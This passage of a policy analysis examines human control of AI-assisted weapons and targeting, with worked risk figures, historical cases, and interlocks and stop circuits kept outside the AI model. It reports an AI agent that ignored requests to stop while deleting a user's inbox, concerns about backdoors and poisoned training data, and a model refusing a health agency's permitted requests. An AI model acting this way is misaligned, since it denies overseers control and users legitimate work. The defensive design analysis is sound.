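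More people can hold the authority to abort than the authority to fire. Suppose each of four crew members has a 50% chance of noticing a wrong target and a 1% chance of stopping a good shot by mistake. If only one has a stop button, the crew stops half of the wrong engagements. If all four have one, the crew stops 94% of the wrong engagements and about 4% of the right ones. These figures depend on the crew members judging independently, so four people watching the same display would stop fewer of the wrong engagements. The extra buttons are worth having for a strike on a building, which can usually go ahead the next day if someone stops it by mistake, but they may not be worth having for a gun that has only seconds to protect a runway.

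Whoever assesses a strike should not depend on the system that chose the target, because a model that misclassified a clinic as an arms depot may well report afterwards that the depot was destroyed. In the American campaign against Iran in 2026, AI tools helped to select targets and also evaluated the strikes, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

### Approval, veto and advance limits

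A person can approve each shot, supervise the weapon with the power to veto a shot, or authorise it in advance to attack within set limits. The main difference is that if the person does nothing further, the weapon holds fire in the first case but can attack in the other two.

| | Approval of each shot | Supervision with a veto | Advance authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The weapon holds fire | The weapon fires | The weapon fires if the target is within the limits |
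| Time available | Enough to examine every target | Enough to notice and stop an error | Too little for anyone to intervene |
| Reversibility | Suits harm that nobody can undo | Needs a point at which stopping still prevents the harm | Suits places where a mistake would do little harm |
| Communications | Needs a link until the shot | Needs a fast link until the last chance to stop | Works without a link |

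The time available to approve a shot depends on the target's speed and the distance at which it is detected. A drone detected 3 kilometres away and flying at 40 metres a second takes 60 seconds to reach the point 600 metres out where the battery must fire. If an officer needs 20 seconds to examine each track, the officer can approve each shot for up to three drones. If ten arrive together, the officer has six seconds for each. A missile that leaves only 15 seconds gives the officer too little time even if it arrives alone.

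The battery could therefore change its arrangement as the workload changes. On a quiet day, the officer would approve each shot. In a mass attack, the officer would approve all tracks from one direction as a group but still examine anything near the airliners' approach path. Someone has to write the switching rule in advance, and the crew has to know which arrangement is in force.

A veto that nobody has time to use gives no protection. On the earlier fault tree's assumption that the crew stops nine wrong engagements in ten, independent errors alone would lead to one shot at a crewed aircraft in about 42 years. If the crew has only two seconds to intervene and in practice stops nothing, the rate rises to one in about four years.

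Advance authorisation becomes riskier the longer it lasts. Suppose a loitering munition may attack any rocket launcher in a valley. Two lorries drive through the valley every hour, and the model mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher. The expected number of mistaken attacks is 0.01 for a 30-minute authorisation and 0.16 for an eight-hour one. By the end of the eight hours, the commander's knowledge of who is in the valley is also hours out of date.

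Jamming can force a choice between these arrangements while a munition is in flight. One reasonable compromise is to require human approval while the link works and, if the link fails, to let the munition finish an attack only if a person has already approved the target.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service. The current version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is mainly a rule about design. A weapon must allow that judgment, but it can comply even if its operator approves everything without looking.

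The Department of Defense attaches some firm duties to the rule. The operator's display must make clear which actions the person performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. Commanders must use each weapon in line with its design, testing and training. Senior officials must check that certain autonomous weapons allow for human judgement before approving them.

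The directive's glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment". It sets no minimum time per decision, no maximum number of targets per person and no list of evidence that the person must see. It also gives no way to measure whether anyone exercised judgement. Some flexibility makes sense, because a rule suited to planned strikes would make a ship's gun unusable. But an inspector cannot fail a unit on the word "appropriate" alone, so each programme has to define the word in numbers for its own weapon.

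Targeting software that does not count as part of a weapon falls outside the rule. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by such software's recommendations and by the weapons themselves. A Senate defence bill would write human judgement into law but does not specify what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

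### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and which the United States calls Operation Epic Fury, is the main current case of AI-assisted targeting. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say this was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

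The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Claude's part is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said commanders can now identify a target, choose a course of action and set the strike in motion from one system. They previously consulted eight or nine systems.

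Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Whether they could do so carefully depends on how many people review the targets and how much time they have. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without a break, would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people dividing the same targets would have about 29 minutes for each, or half that if they worked 12-hour shifts.

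Nobody has published how long the reviews took, and 86 seconds is not an estimate of it. The United States and Israel had spent "thousands of hours" building target lists before the war, so much of the review could have happened earlier. Targets also normally pass through legal advisers to a commander, usually of three-star rank. The calculation is more useful for planning:

reviewers needed = targets a day × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer works a day

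If each review takes 30 minutes and reviewers work 12 hours a day, a headquarters needs 42 reviewers to check 1,000 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Maven that puts the program's pace as high as 5,000 targets in a day, which would require about 208 reviewers. A headquarters that buys software to produce five times as many targets but adds no reviewers cuts each review to six minutes, perhaps without realizing it.

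### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyiba primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and satellite images showed a play area by 2017.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March into the strike on an Iranian school (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings (Associated Press, 2026). In September a United Nations fact-finding mission, which cannot bring criminal cases, said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strikes on the school and on a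 sports facility, and that they were war crimes (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

Most of what is known about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from anonymous officials. Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). According to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

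No public finding establishes that AI selected the school or caused the mistake. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more probable. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list already. If the accounts of the warnings are right, software flagged a problem and commanders overrode it, which is almost the opposite of trusting a machine too much. The pace AI made feasible may still have added to the pressure to skip checks. The Post's sources said that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the campaign's speed and scale, but that does not show how much of the speed came from AI.

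The case affects how review time should be divided. Suppose 100 of 1,000 targets carry a warning about old intelligence. Twenty reviewers working around the clock have 480 hours a day between them. They could give each flagged target two hours and still have almost 19 minutes for each of the others. A warning is useful only if it changes someone's work in this way. A commander who overrides a warning should have to do so under their own name, one target at a time.

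### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. The Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system, can classify a track and either recommend an engagement or carry it out automatically.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft was descending towards the battery and did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

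The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered weapons from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The crew's training had concentrated on reacting quickly and trusting the system, and had covered little about recognising false alarms. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

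On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes how the automation contributed. After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false track of a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, meaning to keep the decision to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

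In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it called for more operator involvement and control. The panel also noted that Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in a war with about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to kill someone. Counting only those nine missiles and the two aircraft that Patriots engaged, 18% of engagements were wrong.

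Each shoot-down calls for a different remedy. People did approve firing on the Tornado, but they had a minute to decide, one source of information and training that favoured firing. In the F/A-18's case, the main failure was not showing the Patriot crew which decisions the machine was making at that moment. Directive 3000.09 now requires displays to make that division clear. However, its senior review does not apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attack, and a Patriot used for that purpose would be exempt.

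### Petrov's judgement in 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. He had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

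In a 1999 interview with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*, Petrov explained his reasoning. A real first strike would hardly begin with five missiles, the satellite system was new and flawed, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He still put the odds of a real attack at about even.

The Petrov case shows that a person can correct a machine that reports a false alarm with high confidence, but not how often people will. Even if only one officer in 20 would have made the same call, there was a 5% chance that such an officer was on duty, so a single success is compatible with almost any success rate. The case is also famous because it ended well. It tests only the "never" half of the always/never requirement, and an officer inclined to doubt warnings would have been slower to report a real attack. It also doesn't establish that a different report would have started a war, because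 Petrov did not control any missiles and senior leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch.

Petrov's situation differed from the Patriot crew's in ways that a designer can copy. Petrov had a second source that did not depend on the satellites, knew of specific reasons to distrust the system, and had no standing instruction to fire. The Patriot crew had none of these advantages. Armies could give ordinary officers a second source, so the comparison does not show that they need more people like Petrov.

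### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgement. Researchers have measured it in several recent experiments, though none used trained military staff reviewing real targets.

| Experiment | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | 44 doctors with AI training | Diagnostic scores were about 73% with partly wrong AI advice and 85% with correct advice |
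| Beck and colleagues (2025) | 2,784 people checking AI labels on images | People who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong labels |
| Horowitz and Kahn (2024) | 9,000 adults in nine countries | People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, and those with more knowledge less so |
| Holbrook and colleagues (2024) | 558 people in two simulated drone-strike tasks | Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50% after random advice from a robot |

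The doctors in Qazi's trial are the closest match to a targeting staff, because they were professionals working in their own field. Each saw six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Training in AI did not prevent these errors from lowering the doctors' scores. With 22 doctors in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

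Holbrook's experiments are the closest to this subject. Participants briefly saw images, labelled each as an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's randomly chosen opinion. When the robot disagreed with them, they usually changed their minds. They would have done better without any advice. However, they were untrained, nobody's life was at stake, and they had no record of the robot's past mistakes that would have shown them its advice was worthless.

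In many organisations, approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation. Beck's experiment suggests that the extra work of rejecting a target is enough to make people let errors through. A staff could make the effort equal by requiring a short reason for either choice.

Human review catches more errors when the reviewer judges independently of the machine. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall and less than 30% of the time in bad weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. The software has probably improved since. But at the overall rates, a machine and an analyst who judged separately would both be wrong about 6% of the time (0.40 × 0.16), while an analyst who simply followed the machine would be wrong 40% of the time. An analyst who records a judgement before seeing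 the machine's is more likely to stay independent, though this slows the review somewhat.

### Where human judgement helps most

Many critics think that human approval is often nominal. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that approval may not ensure control because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kane and Chaudhry add that language models write fluent recommendations, with coordinates and priorities, which encourages people to defer to them. The experiments support this concern, which is a reason to improve the conditions of review but does not show that removing the reviewer would be safer. In the doctors' trial, people who followed bad advice did worse than those with good advice, but the trial did not test the AI acting alone.

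The opposite criticism is that people can make a defensive engagement worse. If an operator hesitates for ten seconds, a drone flying at 40 metres a second comes 400 metres closer. People under stress can also misread correct data. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending to attack. A rule that blocked fire on a climbing aircraft might have saved the airliner. Human control in the last minute is therefore not always the safer choice.

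A third view holds that people should exercise their judgement earlier, when they set the limits. A commander who decides days ahead what a battery may shoot at can consult lawyers, check flight schedules and argue with the engineers. For fast defensive weapons, judgement clearly does most good at this stage, because nobody can add much in the last 15 seconds. The limits can also include the rule about climbing aircraft that the *Vincennes* lacked.

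Minab shows the weakness of judging early, because a sound decision can become wrong without anyone noticing. The site had once been part of a naval base. An advance approval therefore needs an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it. For a fixed building, there is also seldom a good reason to rely on advance approval alone. The building will still be there in an hour, the damage cannot be undone, and headquarters usually has a working link to the ship that will fire, so it is better for a person to check the target again shortly before launch.

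### Signs that supervision has become nominal

An approval rate near 100% is the most obvious warning sign, but it is ambiguous, because reviewers should approve almost everything if the software is almost always right. The approval rate has to be compared with the software's known error rate. If 50 in every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject only 2, they have approved at least 48 wrong ones.

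The staff can resolve the ambiguity by including targets it knows are wrong in an exercise. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their catch rate is about 60%, with a plausible range of 46% to 74%. The fault tree should use that figure instead of a guess.

Review times are easier to collect because the software already logs them. A target file with 2,000 words of text takes about eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace, before anyone looks at the images. If the median review lasts 40 seconds, most reviewers are reading a summary, and probably one that the same software wrote. Other signs in the logs are:

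- reviews of flagged or unusual targets take no longer than the rest;
- reviewers approve targets in batches, or at the same speed in the last hour of a shift as in the first;
- people override warnings without giving a name or a reason;
- nobody has used the abort in months of exercises, or the crew cannot say which mode the weapon is in.

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation. For example, a reviewer might approve 20 targets together because they are 20 aircraft on one runway. When several signs appear at once, the commander should cut the number of targets or add reviewers. Until then, the safety analysis should not count the human check as a safeguard.

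## Building limits and stop mechanisms outside the AI model

An AI model will sometimes pick the wrong target, and its crew will sometimes miss the mistake. The final permission to use force should therefore depend on a few simple parts that the model cannot change or imitate. These parts, called interlocks, block an action until a separate condition is met. The strong links in nuclear warheads are interlocks, and weapons that fire every day can use cheaper ones.

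### A separate release circuit

In the fictional counter-drone battery, one computer runs the classifier and the tracking software, aims the gun and requests each shot. A separate box, the release unit, supplies the firing current. It has its own clock and shot counter, a sensor that measures where the gun is pointing, and a small radar that measures the speed and height of whatever is in that direction. It supplies the current only if the shot is within every limit and nobody has pressed the stop button.

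| Limit | Setting | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Area | No firing towards the terminal, nearby housing or the approach path | A friendly aircraft elsewhere over the base |
| Time | Permission lasts 30 minutes | A wrong shot within the 30 minutes |
| Target class | Only objects slower than 55 metres a second and below 300 metres | A helicopter or light aircraft flying low and slowly |
| Number of shots | Ten bursts per permission | A mistake in the first ten |

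The four limits and the stop button are five yes-or-no conditions, so engineers can test all 32 combinations, but they cannot test every possible input to the classifier. The computer cannot write to the release unit, and changing a limit requires two people with keys standing beside the unit.

A limit on target class is the hardest to enforce this way, because simple parts cannot recognise a drone. They can only measure something that usually separates drones from airliners, such as speed. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 crewed aircraft that pass each month fly too fast or too high for the release unit to allow a shot. Swapped identities in the tracker, the main danger in the battery's fault tree, can no longer cause a shot at these aircraft, because the unit ignores the tracker's labels. The expected rate of firing at a crewed aircraft falls from once in about four years to once in about 76.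 Fixing the tracker as well would reduce it to once in about 830 years, close to the limit of once in 1,000. The 76-year and 830-year figures assume that the small radar always works.

The limit would also make the release unit block a correct shot at a jet-powered drone flying faster than 55 metres a second. The commander needs a way to lift that one limit during such an attack, but the battery loses the limit's protection while it is lifted.

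An authorisation that expires is safer than one that lasts until somebody cancels it, because a lost renewal stops the gun from firing, while a lost cancellation leaves it able to fire. Losing the use of the gun is bad during a raid but harmless on most days. A crew that renews every 30 minutes does so 48 times a day, so if 1% of renewals fail, the authorisation lapses about every second day. A warning five minutes before expiry, with time for a second attempt, cuts this to about once in seven months if the attempts fail independently. Tired crews will be tempted to write a script that renews the authorisation automatically, so renewal should require a physical key.

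Planning software needs an equivalent. An AI agent that assigns munitions to targets should send its taskings through a gateway, a small separate program that holds the credentials needed to task the munitions. If an officer has approved 20 targets, the gateway passes taskings for those 20 and rejects any others, regardless of the justification the agent provides. The agent must have no access to the gateway's credentials or settings.

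Built-in limits can reduce the harm a weapon does even when nobody can recall it. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, compares two pieces of malware that spread far beyond their targets. Stuxnet, built to damage Iranian centrifuges, reached computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. NotPetya, a Russian worm aimed at Ukraine in 2017, had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage.

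Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to keep within its commander's limits on time and area. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or ask the operator. The 2012 version limited only time. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed the addition of area but criticised much of the rest. The directive does not specify where the limits must be held. A boundary stored in the same software as the AI model would comply, although one faulty update could remove it. To keep the limits outside the model, a programme has to include that in its own requirements.

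### When the link fails

Jamming can cut a munition off from its operator at any point in its flight. Designers have four basic choices for what the munition does next.

| Behaviour | What the munition does | Cost under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Circles without attacking until the link returns | The enemy only has to jam until the battery runs out |
| Return | Flies back to a recovery point | The strike is lost, and an armed munition flies over friendly troops, perhaps without satellite navigation |
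| Continue | Carries out its last order | Nobody can call it off if the situation changes |
| Disable itself | Makes its warhead safe and comes down | A jammer destroys the munition as surely as a missile would, and the enemy may recover it |

Suppose a unit launches 100 munitions at vehicles that an officer has approved, and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them. In 2% of cases, something changes after launch that should stop the attack, such as an ambulance pulling up. If the munitions hold, return or disable themselves, the unit loses 60 strikes. If they continue, it loses none, but about one of the 60 hits something that an operator would have spared. Under the rule for when an alert justifies firing, continuing is better only if a wrong attack is less than 49 times as bad as a lost one (0.98 ÷ 0.02). That may be true for a trench line in open country, but it would not be true in a town.

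The best response to a lost link also changes during the flight. A munition that loses its link before anyone has approved a target should return or disable itself. If a target has been approved, the munition could continue for a few minutes, after which the approval expires and the warhead makes itself safe. The battery's crew is beside the gun, so its most important link is to air traffic control. If that link fails, the battery could go back to human approval of every shot.

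Under the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on or integrated with an uncrewed platform could not select and engage new targets by itself if communications degraded or failed. It could continue attacking targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 directive has no such rule.

The omission has a limited effect because the Department of Defense still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone designed to select its own targets once jammed has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs senior approval unless it falls under an exemption for defensive or non-lethal systems. But the old rule specified exactly what engineers had to build and what testers had to try, which the definition does not. The Pentagon should restore the rule in the revision that the White House has ordered.

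The 2023 text also dropped a phrase about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". At a briefing that Human Rights Watch attended, an unnamed Pentagon official said the change was for technical accuracy, and that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The directive still covers the threat in substance, because it elsewhere requires protection against unauthorised parties who interfere with a weapon.

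Weapons that can continue an attack after losing contact with their operators are already in use. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal, pick out and prioritise targets with its camera, and detonate on impact. The 2012 rule would have allowed an American drone to do this within the group its operator had selected, but not to move on to a different group.

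### What a stop command needs

The stop command needs a path that does not run through the AI model. CNAS describes an AI agent that began rapidly deleting the inbox of its user, a safety researcher at Meta, and ignored requests to stop. Those requests were instructions to the agent, so they worked only if it complied. In the battery, the stop button should have its own wire to the release unit, bypassing the computer that runs the model, so that pressing the button cuts the firing current.

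The stop order must also reach the weapon while it can still abort the attack. Suppose a munition is diving at 50 metres a second when an observer sees an ambulance arrive.

| Step | Observer reports to commander | Observer can send the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Report, or press the button | 4 seconds | 1 second |
| Commander decides | 3 seconds | None |
| The order travels and the munition checks it | 1 second | 1 second |
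| The munition pulls out of its dive | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Total | 11 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Distance covered | 550 metres | 250 metres |

If the ambulance appears when the munition is 400 metres away, only the observer's own stop button can save the ambulance. A faster radio would shorten the delay by at most a second, so the programme would gain more by changing who has the authority to stop an attack.

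The weapon must check that a stop order is genuine, or an enemy could stop it with a fake one. Each order should carry a different code, so that an enemy cannot reuse a recorded order. The receiver should not lock after several wrong codes, because an enemy could then block genuine stop orders by sending fake ones.

Crews need to test the stop regularly, because a broken stop circuit gives no sign of the fault until somebody needs it. If faults appear at random and a test reveals them, the average chance that the circuit is broken is roughly

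fault rate × time between tests ÷ 2

With one fault every ten years and a test once a year, the chance that the stop is broken when it is needed is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%. Weekly tests reduce it to about 1 in 1,000 and daily tests to about 1 in 7,300. The battery's limit for late cease-fires is 1 in 10,000 orders, so the crew would have to test the stop at least every 17 hours, or in practice once a shift. Each test has to cover the whole path from the button to the firing current. Some should take place under jamming and without warning.

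### An easy stop can disarm the force

An enemy can try to trigger any mechanism for stopping a weapon. In one design, a munition has permission to operate only while it receives a signal that repeats every second, and it stops if the signal is lost. The commander can be confident of stopping the munition by ending the signal, but anyone with a jammer can be equally confident of stopping it by blocking the signal.

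Fleet-wide stops carry the greatest risk. Suppose 50 air-defense batteries each face ten drones and normally let 2% through, so ten of the 500 drones reach their targets. If all the batteries accept the same stop code and an enemy obtains it, all 500 could get through. If each battery has its own code, one leaked code would let through all ten drones facing that battery and about ten elsewhere. Stopping the whole fleet would then take 50 messages, which a computer can send in a moment.

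The more weapons a stop order affects, the stricter its controls should therefore be. Any crew member can press the stop button on a single gun without a code, because an enemy would have to be at the gun to misuse it. Stopping every battery in the country should require two people with separate codes, and the order should lapse after perhaps ten minutes unless they renew it. When a battery receives a stop order, it should immediately alert its crew and show where the order came from, so that they can challenge a false one.

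Commanders who cannot shut down only part of a weapon system may have to shut down all of it and lose its protection. According to CNAS, the American military effectively took the Patriot system offline for the rest of the invasion after its second shoot-down in 2003. CNAS considers the loss of trust even more damaging than the incidents. A way to disable only the automatic mode, and to show the crew clearly that it was off, might have kept some of the missile defence.

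### Two checks that fail together

Suppose a shot has to pass two checks, and each wrongly allows one bad shot in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as fog or a shared power supply. The shared cause alone gives

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. Failures that happen to coincide add less than one in a million to this.

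| Share of failures in common | Both checks fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

A third check with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would defeat it too. A much cruder check that works differently can do more. If the first check misses one bad shot in 1,000, and the second misses one in 50 but shares no weakness with the first, both miss only one in 50,000 (0.001 × 0.02). That is a fifth of the failure rate with a second accurate check that shares a tenth of the first's failures. This is the reason for the release unit's small radar, which cannot tell a drone from a goose but does not make the classifier's mistakes.

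Two AI models from different companies may not provide independent checks, because both may have learned from the same data. For example, if both trained on the same public collections of aerial photographs, and these contain few paragliders in winter, both may mistake a paraglider for a drone. The buyer can measure the overlap in errors by running both models on the same 100,000 harmless tracks. If each makes 100 errors and the errors are independent, the expected number of shared errors is about 0.1, so the buyer would probably see none. If 30 errors are shared, the models fail together about once in 3,300 tracks, and the safety analysis should use that figure. The test will understate the overlap if its images come from the same sources as the training data. An enemy's decoys could increase the overlap, because a disguise that fools one model may well fool another with similar training.

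### Orders, software and data that nobody has altered

An interlock gives little protection if an intruder can change its settings or send it false permissions. Digital signatures address this. The sender uses a secret key to attach a code that depends on every character of the message, and the receiver uses a matching public key to check it. The weapon holds only the public key, so someone who captures the weapon cannot use that key to sign new orders. Each order should state which weapon it is for, when it was issued and when it expires, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere or later.

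The same method protects software. The battery should load a model only if it carries two signatures, one from the developer and one from the government testers who tried that exact version. A signature proves where software came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was sound when the developer signed it. In 2020, intruders altered an update to the American company SolarWinds' network software before the company signed it, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

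Training data needs protection even earlier. CNAS warns that enemies could tamper with it, or plant false information in the environment for AI systems to collect. Developers should record the source of every image, store an unalterable copy of each dataset, and keep new battlefield images separate until someone has inspected them. Inspecting a sample can still miss tampering that affects only a few images. For example, an analyst might check 500 images at random from 50,000 that arrive in a month. If 1% of the 50,000 have been tampered with, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is more than 99%. If only 0.1% have, the chance drops to 39%, and the analyst still has to recognise the tampering. A test set that the government collects itself and never shows to the developer is a useful second defence.

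Updates create a conflict between speed and security. Directive 3000.09 requires proof that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and testers must confirm that changes have not degraded critical safety features. Saboteurs could exploit a fast update process, so the two signatures should be compulsory even in an emergency, with testers on call to provide theirs. A new model should go to one battery first, then to a few, with the old version ready to restore.

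To check the supply chain, the programme needs a list of every chip, software library and dataset in the weapon and who supplied each one. It should buy the release unit, which everything else depends on, from a supplier that has no role in the AI model.

### Who else can alter or switch off the model

The developer of a model may have more opportunity than any enemy to change or withhold it. NSPM-11, which the White House issued in June 2026, requires that no supplier have this power without the government's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as "no 'kill switches'". The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, that covers companies that want to limit how the government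 uses their products.

The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within days Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

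Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the Pentagon's technical case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. Michael later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, the objection is serious, because such a call in the middle of an engagement would put a company inside the chain of command.

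A federal judge in California rejected the government's case on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself; Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The two limits existed only in the contract and were not technically enforceable. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

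By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it argued mainly that it could not trust Anthropic. It said the company could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery to reflect its own moral and political views. The judge ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the government had denied the company due process, and that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge also noted that Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

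A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a national security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable such models are. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

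Both rulings can stand because, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, the Pentagon made two designations under different laws. The California case concerned a procurement law that covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and the Washington case concerned a 2018 act on supply-chain security. Winning in California therefore did not remove the designation that the appeals court upheld.

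On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the request appears to have been public by early December.

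The government's strongest point is that a developer can build in behaviour before delivery that tests might not reveal. This behaviour need not be malicious. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal during an air raid would be a failure to execute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, makes the related argument that the judge gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

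But excluding one company does little to reduce this risk, since the government accepts that every black-box model carries it. The evidence in the California case clearly favours Anthropic on the narrower question of whether it could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. The practical protections are the same whichever supplier the Pentagon chooses.

| What a supplier might do | Protection that the military controls |
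|---|---|
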